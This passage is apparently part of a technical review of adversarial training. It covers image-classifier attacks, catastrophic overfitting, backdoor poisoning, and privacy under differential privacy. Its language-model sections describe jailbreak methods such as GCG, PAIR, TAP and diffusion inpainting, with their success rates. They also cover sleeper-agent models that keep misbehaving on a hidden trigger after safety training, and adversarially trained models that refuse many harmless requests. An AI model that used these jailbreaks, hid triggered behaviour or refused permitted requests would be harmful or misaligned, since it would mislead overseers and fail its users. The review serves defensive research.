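1. Subtract the current image from the dog photograph to get the difference Δ, the direction in which the image needs to move.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss for the label "goose" with respect to the pixels.
3. Remove the part of Δ that lies along g, which leaves Δ − (g·Δ/‖g‖²)g.
4. Move the image 1% of the way in the remaining direction.
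5. Make a tiny further change that raises the confidence in "goose", to correct any loss from the previous step.
6. Repeat up to 400 times, but stop if the confidence falls more than 0.2 below where it started.

Step 3 keeps the confidence roughly constant because moving at right angles to the gradient barely changes the loss. If an image had only two pixel values, with Δ = (3, 4) and g = (1, 0), the algorithm would drop the 3 and move along (0, 4). An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so removing one direction leaves 150,527 others. This is true of any network, regardless of its training.

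Balasubramanian and colleagues tested about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five targets each. They used two network designs, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer DeiT-S, and compared a standard version of each with one adversarially trained at 4/255. They also mixed the original photograph with two of the final images in different proportions and measured the network's confidence in the original class across the resulting triangle of blends.

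| Network | Largest pixel difference from target | Visual difference from target | Confidence in original photograph | Average confidence over triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 0.746 | 0.057 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.116 | 0.024 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarial training | 0.821 | 0.219 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

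The first two columns of figures show that standard networks have a worse form of this weakness. For the standard ResNet-50, the final image typically differs from the real dog photograph by at most 12 brightness levels, so it is more or less an ordinary adversarial example of a dog. For the adversarially trained networks, the differences must be much larger, and the final image sometimes contains visible traces of the original.

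If someone blends the final image with the original goose photograph, the network stays confident in "goose" for every mixture. With an ordinary adversarial example, such as a dog image perturbed until the network answers "goose", that confidence drops nearly to zero partway through blending it with a real goose photograph.

The triangles give the opposite result for ResNet-50. The standard network loses much of its confidence inside the triangle, while the robust one loses very little. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes this kind of insensitivity worse. Their DeiT-S results don't support that, since the robust version has lower confidence over the triangle and keeps about the same share of its starting confidence as the standard one. On CIFAR-10, the three robust networks' confidence fell by at most 0.1 over more than 99% of the triangle, compared with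 81% for a standard network. But each network has its own triangle, and the robust networks' final images were further from their targets, so the comparison is less fair.

Standard networks are easier than adversarially trained ones to fool into classifying a picture of a dog as a goose. By that measure, the weakness is an old one that adversarial training reduces. In some designs, though, adversarial training may create a wider region between images where the network's confidence stays the same.

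Nobody has found an easy remedy. Training against these images would take 200 to 400 steps per image, compared with seven in Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training. Teaching the network to separate particular pairs of classes probably wouldn't help much, because the paths lead to every other class.

Later evidence from a different method also favours adversarial training. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier experiments with metamers, which are artificial inputs that produce the same activity in some layer of a network as a real input does. Metamers from the deeper layers of vision networks looked like noise to people, so the networks treated images as equivalent that people see as different. Of the remedies tested, adversarial training did the most to make metamers recognisable, although a gap between networks and people remained. This is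 compatible with the MNIST result, which concerns the final label a network gives an input after a small change. Together, the results mean that adversarial training can make a network less like people in one respect and more like them in another.

### Training against a weak attack

PGD is expensive, so developers have long tried to train with a single-step attack, usually the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

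x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The attacker computes one gradient and changes every pixel value by the full budget in one step. This works if the loss rises steadily in that direction, but not if it curves sharply near the image.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that a network can achieve a low training loss against this attack in two ways. It can become robust to all allowed perturbations, which is what the developer wants, or its loss can become so curved near each training image that the gradient points in a useless direction and the attack produces only weak perturbations. They call the second outcome a degenerate minimum. It is possible because the attack uses the gradient of the network being trained, so changing the weights also changes the attack's strength.

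They tested this on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 16/256. Their single-step attack targets the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table gives the percentage of images each network misclassified. "Transferred" is the highest error rate from a set of attacks that used other networks' gradients.

| Inception v3 | Unaltered | Single step | Random step, then single step | Transferred |
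|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 51.2% |
| Single-step adversarial training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 24.2% | 43.3% | – | 33.4% |

The network from single-step training has an error of only 26.6% against the attack it was trained on, but the error rises to 64.8% if the attacker first takes a small random step away from the image, to a point where the curvature is less severe. A two-step attack without the random start reached only 58.3%, so a random first step helped the attacker more than a first step along the network's own gradient.

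There is also direct evidence that the gradient of a network from single-step adversarial training produces weak attacks. Perturbations computed on the standard Inception v3 caused a 39.2% error rate on a different network, Inception v4, compared with 31.1% for perturbations computed on the single-step-trained Inception v3. Inception v4 had no adversarial training, so the lower error can't come from learned resistance.

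Still, the standard network did worse under every attack in the table. Single-step training therefore left much of the old weakness in place but did not make the network easier to fool. It did make the single-step test misleading, because a developer who used only that test would greatly overestimate the network's robustness.

Ensemble adversarial training, the remedy in the last row, takes some of its training perturbations from other networks that no longer change, so the network being trained can't weaken those perturbations. This lowered the error under transferred attacks from 40.8% to 33.4%, but attackers with access to the network itself could still fool it about as easily as before with the random-step attack.

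### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can also work for a while and then suddenly fail, unlike robust overfitting, which is gradual. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this sudden failure catastrophic overfitting. The network fits the weak training attack and loses its robustness to stronger ones, on both training and test images.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) records a collapse on CIFAR-10 in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a second run with more frequent checks, most of the fall happened within 100 batches, as accuracy under PGD dropped from 44% to 11% and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The training loop gave no warning because the network kept resisting the single-step attack. Even under three-step PGD, robust accuracy was 86%.

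After catastrophic overfitting, an adversarially trained network is no more robust than a standard one. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed one CIFAR-10 network until after its collapse. It then classified 80.8% of unaltered images correctly, 76.6% under the single-step attack, and none under PGD. A standard network is equally vulnerable to PGD but classifies about 95% of unaltered images correctly. The old weakness has therefore fully returned, accuracy is lower, and the usual quick test, the single-step attack, does not reveal the failure.

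#### Why does it happen?

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which may well be compatible:

- **The network reads the label from the perturbation.** The attack uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about that label. Zhao and colleagues found patterns in the perturbations that identify the class and work across images. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer.
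- **The network forgets shared features.** *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that features useful for several classes almost disappear from the network when the collapse occurs.
- **The weights drift without affecting the training loss.** Pan compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights from earlier in training. Along the straight line between the two, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robustness fell by 69–77%.

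Pan's explanation is the most useful for understanding why training does not recover. If the loss barely changes as robustness disappears, gradient descent will barely push the weights back. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is more useful for understanding what the network has learned in the meantime. If they are right, the class patterns could be a new weakness, because an attacker might be able to add the pattern for a wrong class to any image. This would not help an attacker with access to the network, since PGD already succeeds every time.

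#### Have the remedies worked?

The first remedy was to start the single-step attack from a random point. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that networks trained this way, or with another fast method that reuses each gradient, can still collapse. It proposed GradAlign, a penalty that keeps the gradients at nearby points aligned, which prevents the collapse but slows training. A faster option, from *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), is to monitor robustness during training and switch to PGD for a few batches whenever it drops. N-FGSM adds stronger noise before the attack.

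*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same network design (ResNet-18 for both CIFAR datasets), with three runs each. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack for some of these methods.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Training time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 7,027 s |
| LIET (removes label information) | 50.0% | 26.6% | 2,605 s |
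| NuAT (penalises inconsistent outputs) | 50.1% | 14.4% | 2,937 s |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 5,612 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 1,941 s |
| Random start only | 43.1% | 21.4% | 1,902 s |
| ELLE (keeps the loss close to linear) | 32.5% | 21.2% | 2,943 s |

The best single-step methods nearly match PGD training in well under half the time, but others remain unreliable. NuAT does well on CIFAR-10 but badly on CIFAR-100. ELLE's results on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is consistent with two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%. Its average under ten-step PGD was 50.7%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the failed run must have looked fine on the test that Pan and Yao used to choose the final version of each network. Developers who use a fast method should therefore test the trained network with a stronger attack than short PGD.

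Pan's own remedy is to keep a running average of the weights and reset to it when robustness on validation images falls too far. The average changes slowly, so it usually stays robust while the current weights collapse. When Pan added this to a training method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs, no run collapsed. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45% on CIFAR-10, practically the same as PGD training with averaged weights, and slightly higher than PGD training on CIFAR-100 with about half the computation. There were only four runs on CIFAR-10. Resetting also does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. Developers can now usually avoid catastrophic overfitting, but *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) still describes it as a risk for many fast methods.

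### Planted backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds mislabeled images containing a small pattern, called the trigger, to the training data. The trained network behaves normally except on images containing the trigger, for which it gives the answer the attacker chose.

Adversarial training can completely stop a backdoor attack. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a backdoor worked every time on a standard network when 5% of the training images were poisoned. On an adversarially trained network, it never worked at that level and worked at most 5% of the time with more poison. The robust network misclassified 2% of its training images with no poison and 7% with 5% poison. This increase equals the poisoned share, which suggests that the network did not learn the false labels. If the trigger fits within the perturbation budget, a robust network has to give the same answer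 with and without it.

Other studies have found the opposite. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises several that found that robustness to some adversarial attacks may make a network more vulnerable to backdoors. The disagreement is probably due to the size of the trigger. A bright patch in one corner far exceeds the usual perturbation budget, so adversarial training doesn't teach the network to ignore it. Adversarial training also favours very reliable clues that an attacker can't erase with small changes, and the patch is such a clue to the false label.

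If so, adversarial training removes a weakness to faint triggers and may create one to conspicuous triggers. A direct comparison provides clear figures for the first effect. The second is plausible but less certain, and testing it would require the same comparison with triggers of different sizes. Until then, developers who train on data from strangers shouldn't rely on adversarial training to keep backdoors out.

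### Attackers who see only the label

Adversarial training tends to flatten the decision boundary, which could help an attacker who sees only the predicted label. Such an attacker usually finds a point on the boundary, sends many slightly different images to estimate which way the boundary faces, and then moves towards the original image. This estimate is more accurate when the boundary is flatter.

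Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword*, measured the effect on a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using ImageNet photographs. They define

robustness gain = perturbation needed for the robust network ÷ perturbation needed for the standard network

with both perturbations measured by Euclidean size. For DeepFool, an attack that has full access to the network, the sizes were 3.618 and 0.209, a gain of about 17. The gain was smaller for attackers who saw only labels, and smallest when they could send few queries. An attack designed for flat boundaries, GeoDA, did about as well as a competing method on the standard network but clearly better on the robust one.

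Flatness also made the attack faster for an attacker with full access to the network. DeepFool treats the network as linear, estimates where the nearest boundary is, and repeats if the estimate was wrong. It typically needed two rounds for the robust network, with a maximum of 4, compared with four rounds for the standard network, with a maximum of 15.

The robust network is still harder to fool. With the same number of queries, every label-only attack tested needed a larger perturbation against it than against the standard network. Even if the gain were 5 instead of 17, the attacker would need a perturbation five times as large. Part of the drop may come from how the gain is calculated. An attacker with few queries finds unnecessarily large perturbations for the standard network, which increases the denominator and lowers the gain.

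A developer who tests only with attacks that have full access may wrongly expect the same improvement against attackers without it. Adding an attack such as GeoDA to the tests would give a more realistic figure, and limiting the number of queries would force attackers to use larger perturbations. The 2021 experiment tested label-only attacks on one pair of networks with 300 photographs, so it is unclear how much flatness helps attackers against the much stronger robust networks of 2025 and 2026.

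## Do language models show the same effects?

Adversarially trained language models have blind spots much like those of image classifiers. They resist the attacks used in training but often fail against others, including ordinary rewordings of requests they would refuse. Researchers don't yet know whether adversarial training also makes these models reveal more about their training data.

### How a language model is adversarially trained

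A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the probabilities it computes for the next one. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. Adversarial training is meant to prevent jailbreaks. An attacker can write any prompt, so text has no natural equivalent of the 8/255 budget.

Text also makes attacks harder to compute. A pixel can change by 2 brightness levels, but a word can't change slightly in the direction of a gradient. Developers have several ways around this:

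- People, or another language model, write attack prompts.
- A program searches for a string of tokens to add to the request. The best-known search is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient).
- PGD perturbs the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model. The result usually corresponds to no real text.
- PGD perturbs the activations, the numbers that later layers compute. This is called latent adversarial training.

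The developer then trains the model to behave well under the attack. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues did this with GCG in *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). For an attack prompt x, a harmful reply h and a refusal r, their loss is

−log(1 − P(h | x)) − log P(r | x) + ordinary training loss

The first term falls from 2.30 to 0.11 when the probability of the harmful reply drops from 90% to 10%. The second term rewards refusal. The third is computed on harmless conversations and keeps the model useful.

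One GCG attack took about 20 minutes, too long to run from scratch at every training step. Mazeika and colleagues' method, R2D2, therefore kept a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each of 500 steps, they took eight prompts from the pool, improved them with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and updated the model's weights. Every 50 steps, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep it varied.

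### One attack in training, many in testing

HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests for comparing attacks and defences. The table gives the share of HarmBench's text-only test requests on which each attack succeeded. In PAIR and TAP, another language model keeps rewriting the request until the attack succeeds.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | Model trained with R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, used in training | 69.4% | 6.3% |
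| AutoPrompt, a similar search | 59.7% | 5.0% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.5% | 13.7% |
| PAIR | 59.1% | 47.8% |
| TAP | 67.8% | 61.9% |
| None (plain request) | 67.8% | 15.0% |

Training against GCG protected well against GCG and its relatives but hardly at all against TAP. The last two rows show this most clearly. Zephyr had so little safety training that TAP worked no better on it than plain requests. The R2D2 model refused most plain requests, but TAP undid nearly all of that improvement.

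The comparison between Zephyr and R2D2 is reasonable but not exact. Both models started from Mistral 7B, and Mazeika and colleagues reused Zephyr's training code, but Zephyr is not the R2D2 model before training.

Even without an attack, the R2D2 model complied with 1.3% of short, self-contained requests and 50.6% of requests that came with a passage of background text. Zephyr complied with 84.9% and 87.7%, respectively, so R2D2's improvement over Zephyr was much smaller for requests with background text.

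### The hidden trigger

A planted behaviour gives a cleaner test because the researchers know exactly which input the training missed. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built language models that behaved well unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger, such as a sign that the year was 2024. They then collected prompts that brought out the bad behaviour without the trigger and trained the model to behave well on them. The model stopped misbehaving on those prompts, but it still misbehaved when the trigger appeared and became better at recognising it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes this as adversarial training strengthening the backdoor.

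This could happen simply because training penalises a model when it responds to something else as if it were the trigger. The model can avoid the penalty by responding only to a more exact version of the trigger. A developer who tested only with similar prompts would then see a well-behaved model.

Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained this behaviour into their models, with a definite trigger, so we can infer little from their result about how often models acquire such behaviour by accident. An accidental fault may also be less consistent and easier to remove. The experiment does show that a model's good behaviour on every attack prompt tried is weak evidence that it will behave well on prompts of a different kind.

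Strengthening a trigger may not require an adversary. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) planted eight trigger words in Llama 2 7B, each of which produced a nonsense reply, and then fine-tuned the model on clean examples. In some settings the triggers became more entrenched. This happened with adversarial perturbations to embeddings and activations, but also with random perturbations, so the entrenchment can't be attributed to the adversary alone.

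### Attacking the activations

Latent adversarial training is meant to address failures that nobody can trigger through the input. If f is the early layers of the network and g is the rest, perturbing the input or embedding x by δ gives g(f(x + δ)). Latent adversarial training keeps the same min-max objective but perturbs the output of f instead, which gives g(f(x) + δ). The hope is that a trigger works by producing some pattern of activations that leads to the bad behaviour. If so, PGD may find that pattern even when the trigger is unknown, and training can then stop the pattern from causing the behaviour.

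Casper and colleagues got mixed results when they perturbed a language model's activations during fine-tuning. With one set of conversations, this removed planted triggers better than perturbing embeddings did. With another set, it was worse at removing the same triggers. The method was also sensitive to the choice of layer, and they found no principled way to set the size of the perturbation.

Sheshadri and colleagues changed the attacker's goal so that the perturbation makes a particular kind of bad reply more likely, as well as raising the loss on the good one. The model learns to give the good reply anyway. They tested this on five models in which other researchers had planted trigger words, and used a separate model to score the safety of the replies, with higher scores being safer. Without the trigger, the trained models scored roughly 3 to 4. The table gives scores for three of the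 five models with the trigger present.

| Trigger word | Before | Preference training | Same, on guessed triggers | Preference training with perturbed activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 0.59 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | −4.04 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | −4.41 | 2.52 |

Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies, helped somewhat in two of these cases, but the score stayed negative in all five models. Training on a red team's guesses at the trigger, the closest match to ordinary adversarial training, raised the score above zero in only one of the five models. Adding perturbed activations worked much better, even without the guesses.

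Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. That claim goes further than their evidence, because they tested different models from those in *Sleeper Agents*, all with fewer than 10 billion weights. They also had harmful text to aim the perturbations at, so they knew roughly what the bad behaviour was, unlike a developer looking for an unknown fault.

The method also helped against jailbreaks. On Llama 3 8B, ordinary refusal training cut the success rate of an attack that writes the start of the model's reply from 48.8% to 13.5%, and adding perturbed embeddings and activations cut it to 6.8%. Refusal training alone raised the success rate of another attack, PAIR, from 8.9% to 14.3%, while the combined method lowered it to 3.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand.

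### Has wider training closed the gap?

Later work has made the training attacks more varied. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) first rewords a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, a method called PAP, and then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded version. The table shows success rates on 40 requests from HarmBench, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. All the models are versions of Zephyr 7B except R2D2, which is a version of a close relative.

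| Trained against | Plain request | PAP | PAIR | GCG | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% |
| GCG (R2D2) | 7.5% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 2.5% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% |
| PAP rewordings | 17.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| Perturbed rewordings (MixAT) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |

(The last column also counts three attacks not shown.)

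Training on GCG left the model vulnerable to rewordings, and vice versa. Training on both rewordings and perturbed embeddings helped against attacks not used in training. Updating the attacks as the model changed also helped. When Dékány and colleagues instead prepared them all in advance on Llama 3 8B before adversarial training, the rate of at least one attack succeeding rose from 25% to 52.5%.

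The R2D2 row differs from the earlier HarmBench results on which attacks work. PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of requests here and on nearly half in HarmBench, while PAP succeeded much more often here. The two studies probably ran the attacks differently. More importantly, in both studies at least one attack not used in training often succeeded.

Adversarial training also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On a set of 250 harmless requests designed to test for this, Zephyr without adversarial training answered 98.8%, the R2D2 model 33.6% and the MixAT model 74.0%. This resembles excessive invariance in image classifiers, because the models still refuse when the request is no longer harmful.

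#### A new attack

The MixAT figures did not stay low under the next attack. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested several defences with an attack they call inpainting. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given a harmful reply, the model fills in prompts that could plausibly have led to that reply. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests.

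| Training | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | Inpainting | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33% | 39% | 30% | 98% | 100% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 0% | 4% | 13% | 88% | 88% |
| Perturbed activations | 1% | 9% | 15% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG added | 1% | 4% | 3% | 77% | 77% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 2% | 8% | 8% | 32% | 36% |

Dékány and colleagues had reported that at least one attack succeeded on 15% of requests against the version of MixAT with GCG added. In the new test, which used the same base model but included inpainting among the attacks, the figure was 77%. The requests also differed, but inpainting accounts for almost all the failures in the new test. Activation-level training did no better than the other methods in this test, despite its good results on hidden triggers.

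Hu and colleagues explain these failures the same way as blind spots in image classifiers, arguing that a few hundred training prompts can't represent everything people might write. They give the example of requests in the past tense or in another language, which have worked against earlier models without any search for adversarial prompts.

As a remedy, they had the diffusion model write 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour in the training set, kept the 16 that worked best, and trained on those with perturbed embeddings. In a separate experiment, going from one prompt per behaviour to 16 lowered the success rate of inpainting from 54% to 22%. Training on 16 ineffective prompts protected the model less than training on one effective prompt, so the number of prompts alone doesn't explain the gain.

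Both parts of the training were necessary. Inpainting succeeded only 23% of the time against a model trained on the generated prompts without perturbations, but an attack that makes random changes to the text succeeded 88% of the time. When the training included perturbations, the random-change attack never succeeded.

They also give a bound. Suppose the worst-case loss around a prompt never exceeds M, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by an average total variation distance of τ, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. Then

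|true average loss under attack − average loss on generated prompts| ≤ 2Mτ

With τ = 0.1, the two averages differ by at most 0.2M. Nobody knows τ for real language, so the bound supports using a better generator but doesn't guarantee anything about a particular model.

The new method trains on prompts from the same diffusion model that carries out the inpainting attack, so the 32% in this one row doesn't measure performance against an unseen attack. Past-tense or translated requests would be a fairer test, but the main comparison includes neither.

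#### Where protection carries over

Protection seems to carry over better to larger attacks of the same kind than to different kinds. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical and experimental evidence that training on added strings of one length protects against much longer ones, up to a length that grows with the square of the training length. Attacks spread over several turns are a different kind, and *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, attributes their success to safety training data that consists mostly of short, single exchanges.

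All these success rates depend on automated judges, which make mistakes. *Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) shows that judges often mark vague or useless answers as harmful. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the "successes" were false. HarmBench counts a clear attempt as a success even if the answer is wrong. The percentages therefore probably overestimate the true danger, but judging errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 9% versus 94% on the same model.

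### Do they leak more training data?

A brief search found no study that measured membership inference or data extraction on a language model before and after adversarial training. The image results can't substitute for such a study, because the language studies used adversarial training only in a short final stage on harmful requests and did not perturb the much larger body of text from earlier training.

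HarmBench includes the closest comparison, a set of 100 requests for copyrighted text. The R2D2 model reproduced the text for 7% of plain requests, and Zephyr did so for 11%. Under the TAP attack, the rates were 12% for R2D2 and 9% for Zephyr. These differences are small, and the test measures whether a model will recite well-known works, so it doesn't measure privacy.

Sheshadri and colleagues used activation-level training to remove Llama 2 7B's knowledge of the Harry Potter books, then tried to recover it with jailbreaks. The model's familiarity score fell from 0.463 to 0.066 with an ordinary unlearning method, and to 0.034 when they added perturbed activations. The technique can therefore help remove chosen material, but the experiment doesn't show how it affects the model's other knowledge.

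The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a language model on the same private text, adversarially train one of them, and run the same membership inference attack on both. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes a suitable attack that needs no shadow models. It looks at the tokens a fine-tuned model predicts wrongly and checks whether the model still gives the correct tokens more probability than the original model did. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found 14.0% of the training records, compared with 1.8% for earlier work.

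## Can a model be both robust and private?

A model can be both robust and private to a degree. Simple changes to adversarial training remove part of the extra leakage, sometimes while improving robustness. In most experiments, a mathematical guarantee of privacy lowers accuracy considerably unless the developer starts from a network pre-trained on public images.

### Cheap measures

**Temperature scaling** makes the network's confidence values less extreme. A classifier computes a score gᵢ for each class and converts the scores to confidence values. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a number T first:

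confidence in class i = exp(gᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ/T)

Suppose the correct label has a score of 8 and nine other labels each have a score of 0. Raising the temperature T from 1 to 4 lowers the confidence in the correct label from 99.7% to 45%, but the network still predicts that label. When Song and colleagues raised T on adversarially trained face and clothing networks, membership attacks became less accurate and classification accuracy did not change.

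But this protection is weak. An attacker who has the network can set T back to 1, and one who perturbs the image and checks only the predicted label doesn't need confidence values.

Regularisation works better because it changes what the network learns. For example, Song and colleagues halved the robust generalisation gap on Yale Face with a penalty. The table gives the advantage of the better of the two threshold attacks.

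| Adversarially trained network | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 96.7% | 77.6% | 37.7% |
| Yale Face, with penalty | 94.8% | 88.5% | 26.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.9% | 68.1% | 29.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, with penalty | 87.0% | 78.7% | 3.0% |

The penalty raised robust accuracy by more than 10 points on both datasets and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2 to 4 points. The resulting network leaked much less than the standard one on clothing, where the attacker's advantage against the standard network was 14.2%, but still leaked more than twice as much on faces. These leakage figures are averages from simple attacks, and LiRA might detect more leakage. AWP, which also narrows the robust generalisation gap, reduced the leakage measured with LiRA.

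**Early stopping** ends training before the network has fully fitted its training images. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends it as the baseline for any membership inference defence that lowers accuracy. With standard training, early stopping lowers accuracy too. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, it reduced the reconstruction rate for an undefended face-recognition network from 88.1% to 63.4%, but test accuracy fell from 95.8% to 91.7%. Reversed adversarial training reduces the reconstruction rate much further, but only by making the network easy to fool. *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) found that a defence that trains networks to be less confident was on average 12.5% more accurate than early stopping at a similar membership inference risk. *Semi-Leak* (2022) found that early stopping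 gave the best trade-off of four defences when only some of the training data had labels.

Stopping adversarial training at the right time can reduce privacy leakage and also raise robust accuracy on new images, because it limits robust overfitting. Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024), in *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, tracked leakage over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. The privacy attack became steadily more accurate against the adversarially trained network, but only after about 100 epochs was it more accurate there than against the standard network. On Fashion-MNIST, it remained less accurate against the adversarially trained network throughout, because that network had not yet overfitted. They used a small four-layer network and a threshold attack, so the crossing point will differ for other networks and attacks. Because leakage rose throughout training, the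 best epoch for robustness may still be later than the best one for privacy.

Extra data should help with both robustness and privacy. Hayes proved that in a simple linear setting, the robust classifier's loss gap approaches zero as the amount of data grows without limit, though more slowly than under standard training. Generated images are the easiest way to get more data. But if the developer trained the generator on private photographs, the generated images can carry information about those photographs into the classifier. An auditor should then test the generator's training records for membership, even if the classifier never used them directly.

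### What differential privacy guarantees

None of these measures comes with a guarantee, so a better attack could undo their apparent success. Differential privacy does provide one. It is a property of the training method M. Suppose two training sets, D and D′, differ in one record. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained networks,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^εₚ · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

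A smaller εₚ means more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure, often 10⁻⁵. (Papers usually write plain ε, which is easy to confuse with the perturbation budget.)

To see what this means for membership inference, let S be all the networks that would lead an attacker to guess "member" for a particular record. If D contains that record and D′ does not, the formula becomes

true-positive rate ≤ e^εₚ · false-positive rate + δ

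*Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020) proves a matching limit on membership advantage, (e^εₚ − 1 + 2δ)/(e^εₚ + 1). With δ = 10⁻⁵, the limits are:

| εₚ | Highest possible membership advantage | Most members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 76% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 91% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 96% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.9% | no limit |

An εₚ of 3 is a strong guarantee in the last column, though it looks almost worthless in the middle column, where it allows an attacker to be right 95% of the time. At the last column's false-positive rate, LiRA found 24% of the members of a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network's training set. No attack could find more than 2% if the training method had an εₚ of 3.

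The guarantee usually covers a single record rather than all of a person's records. If someone has ten photographs in the training set, applying the formula repeatedly gives them a weaker guarantee, with 10εₚ in place of εₚ and a larger δ. This matters for face recognition, where each person typically has many photographs.

### Private gradient descent

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. According to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), both Google and Meta have used it. One training step goes like this:

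1. Pick a random batch of records.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each record.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. This is called clipping.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size B and update the weights.

In symbols, the trainer replaces the usual average gradient with

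(1/B) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + σC · N(0, I) ]

where gᵢ is the gradient for record i and N(0, I) is standard normal noise. If C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, while one of length 0.6 stays as it is. Adding or removing a record therefore can't change the sum by more than C, and the noise hides a change of that size. Each step still reveals a little, so the trainer uses an accounting method to work out the total εₚ for the whole run.

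*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that differentially private training takes 10 to 30 times as long per epoch as ordinary training, because it computes a separate gradient for each example. Adding more noise gives a smaller εₚ but lowers accuracy. The reported εₚ can also be too low. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) points out that most developers shuffle the data and go through it in order, but calculate εₚ as if they had drawn each batch independently at random.

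### Why private adversarial training is difficult

Adversarial training uses each record twice, once to find the perturbation and once to update the weights. With ordinary PGD, this doesn't seem to make the network leak more than its εₚ implies. The perturbation depends only on the record and the current weights, so everything the record contributes to the update still passes through one clipped gradient. Thakkar and colleagues were concerned that the network might leak more because the search for the perturbation is not itself private.

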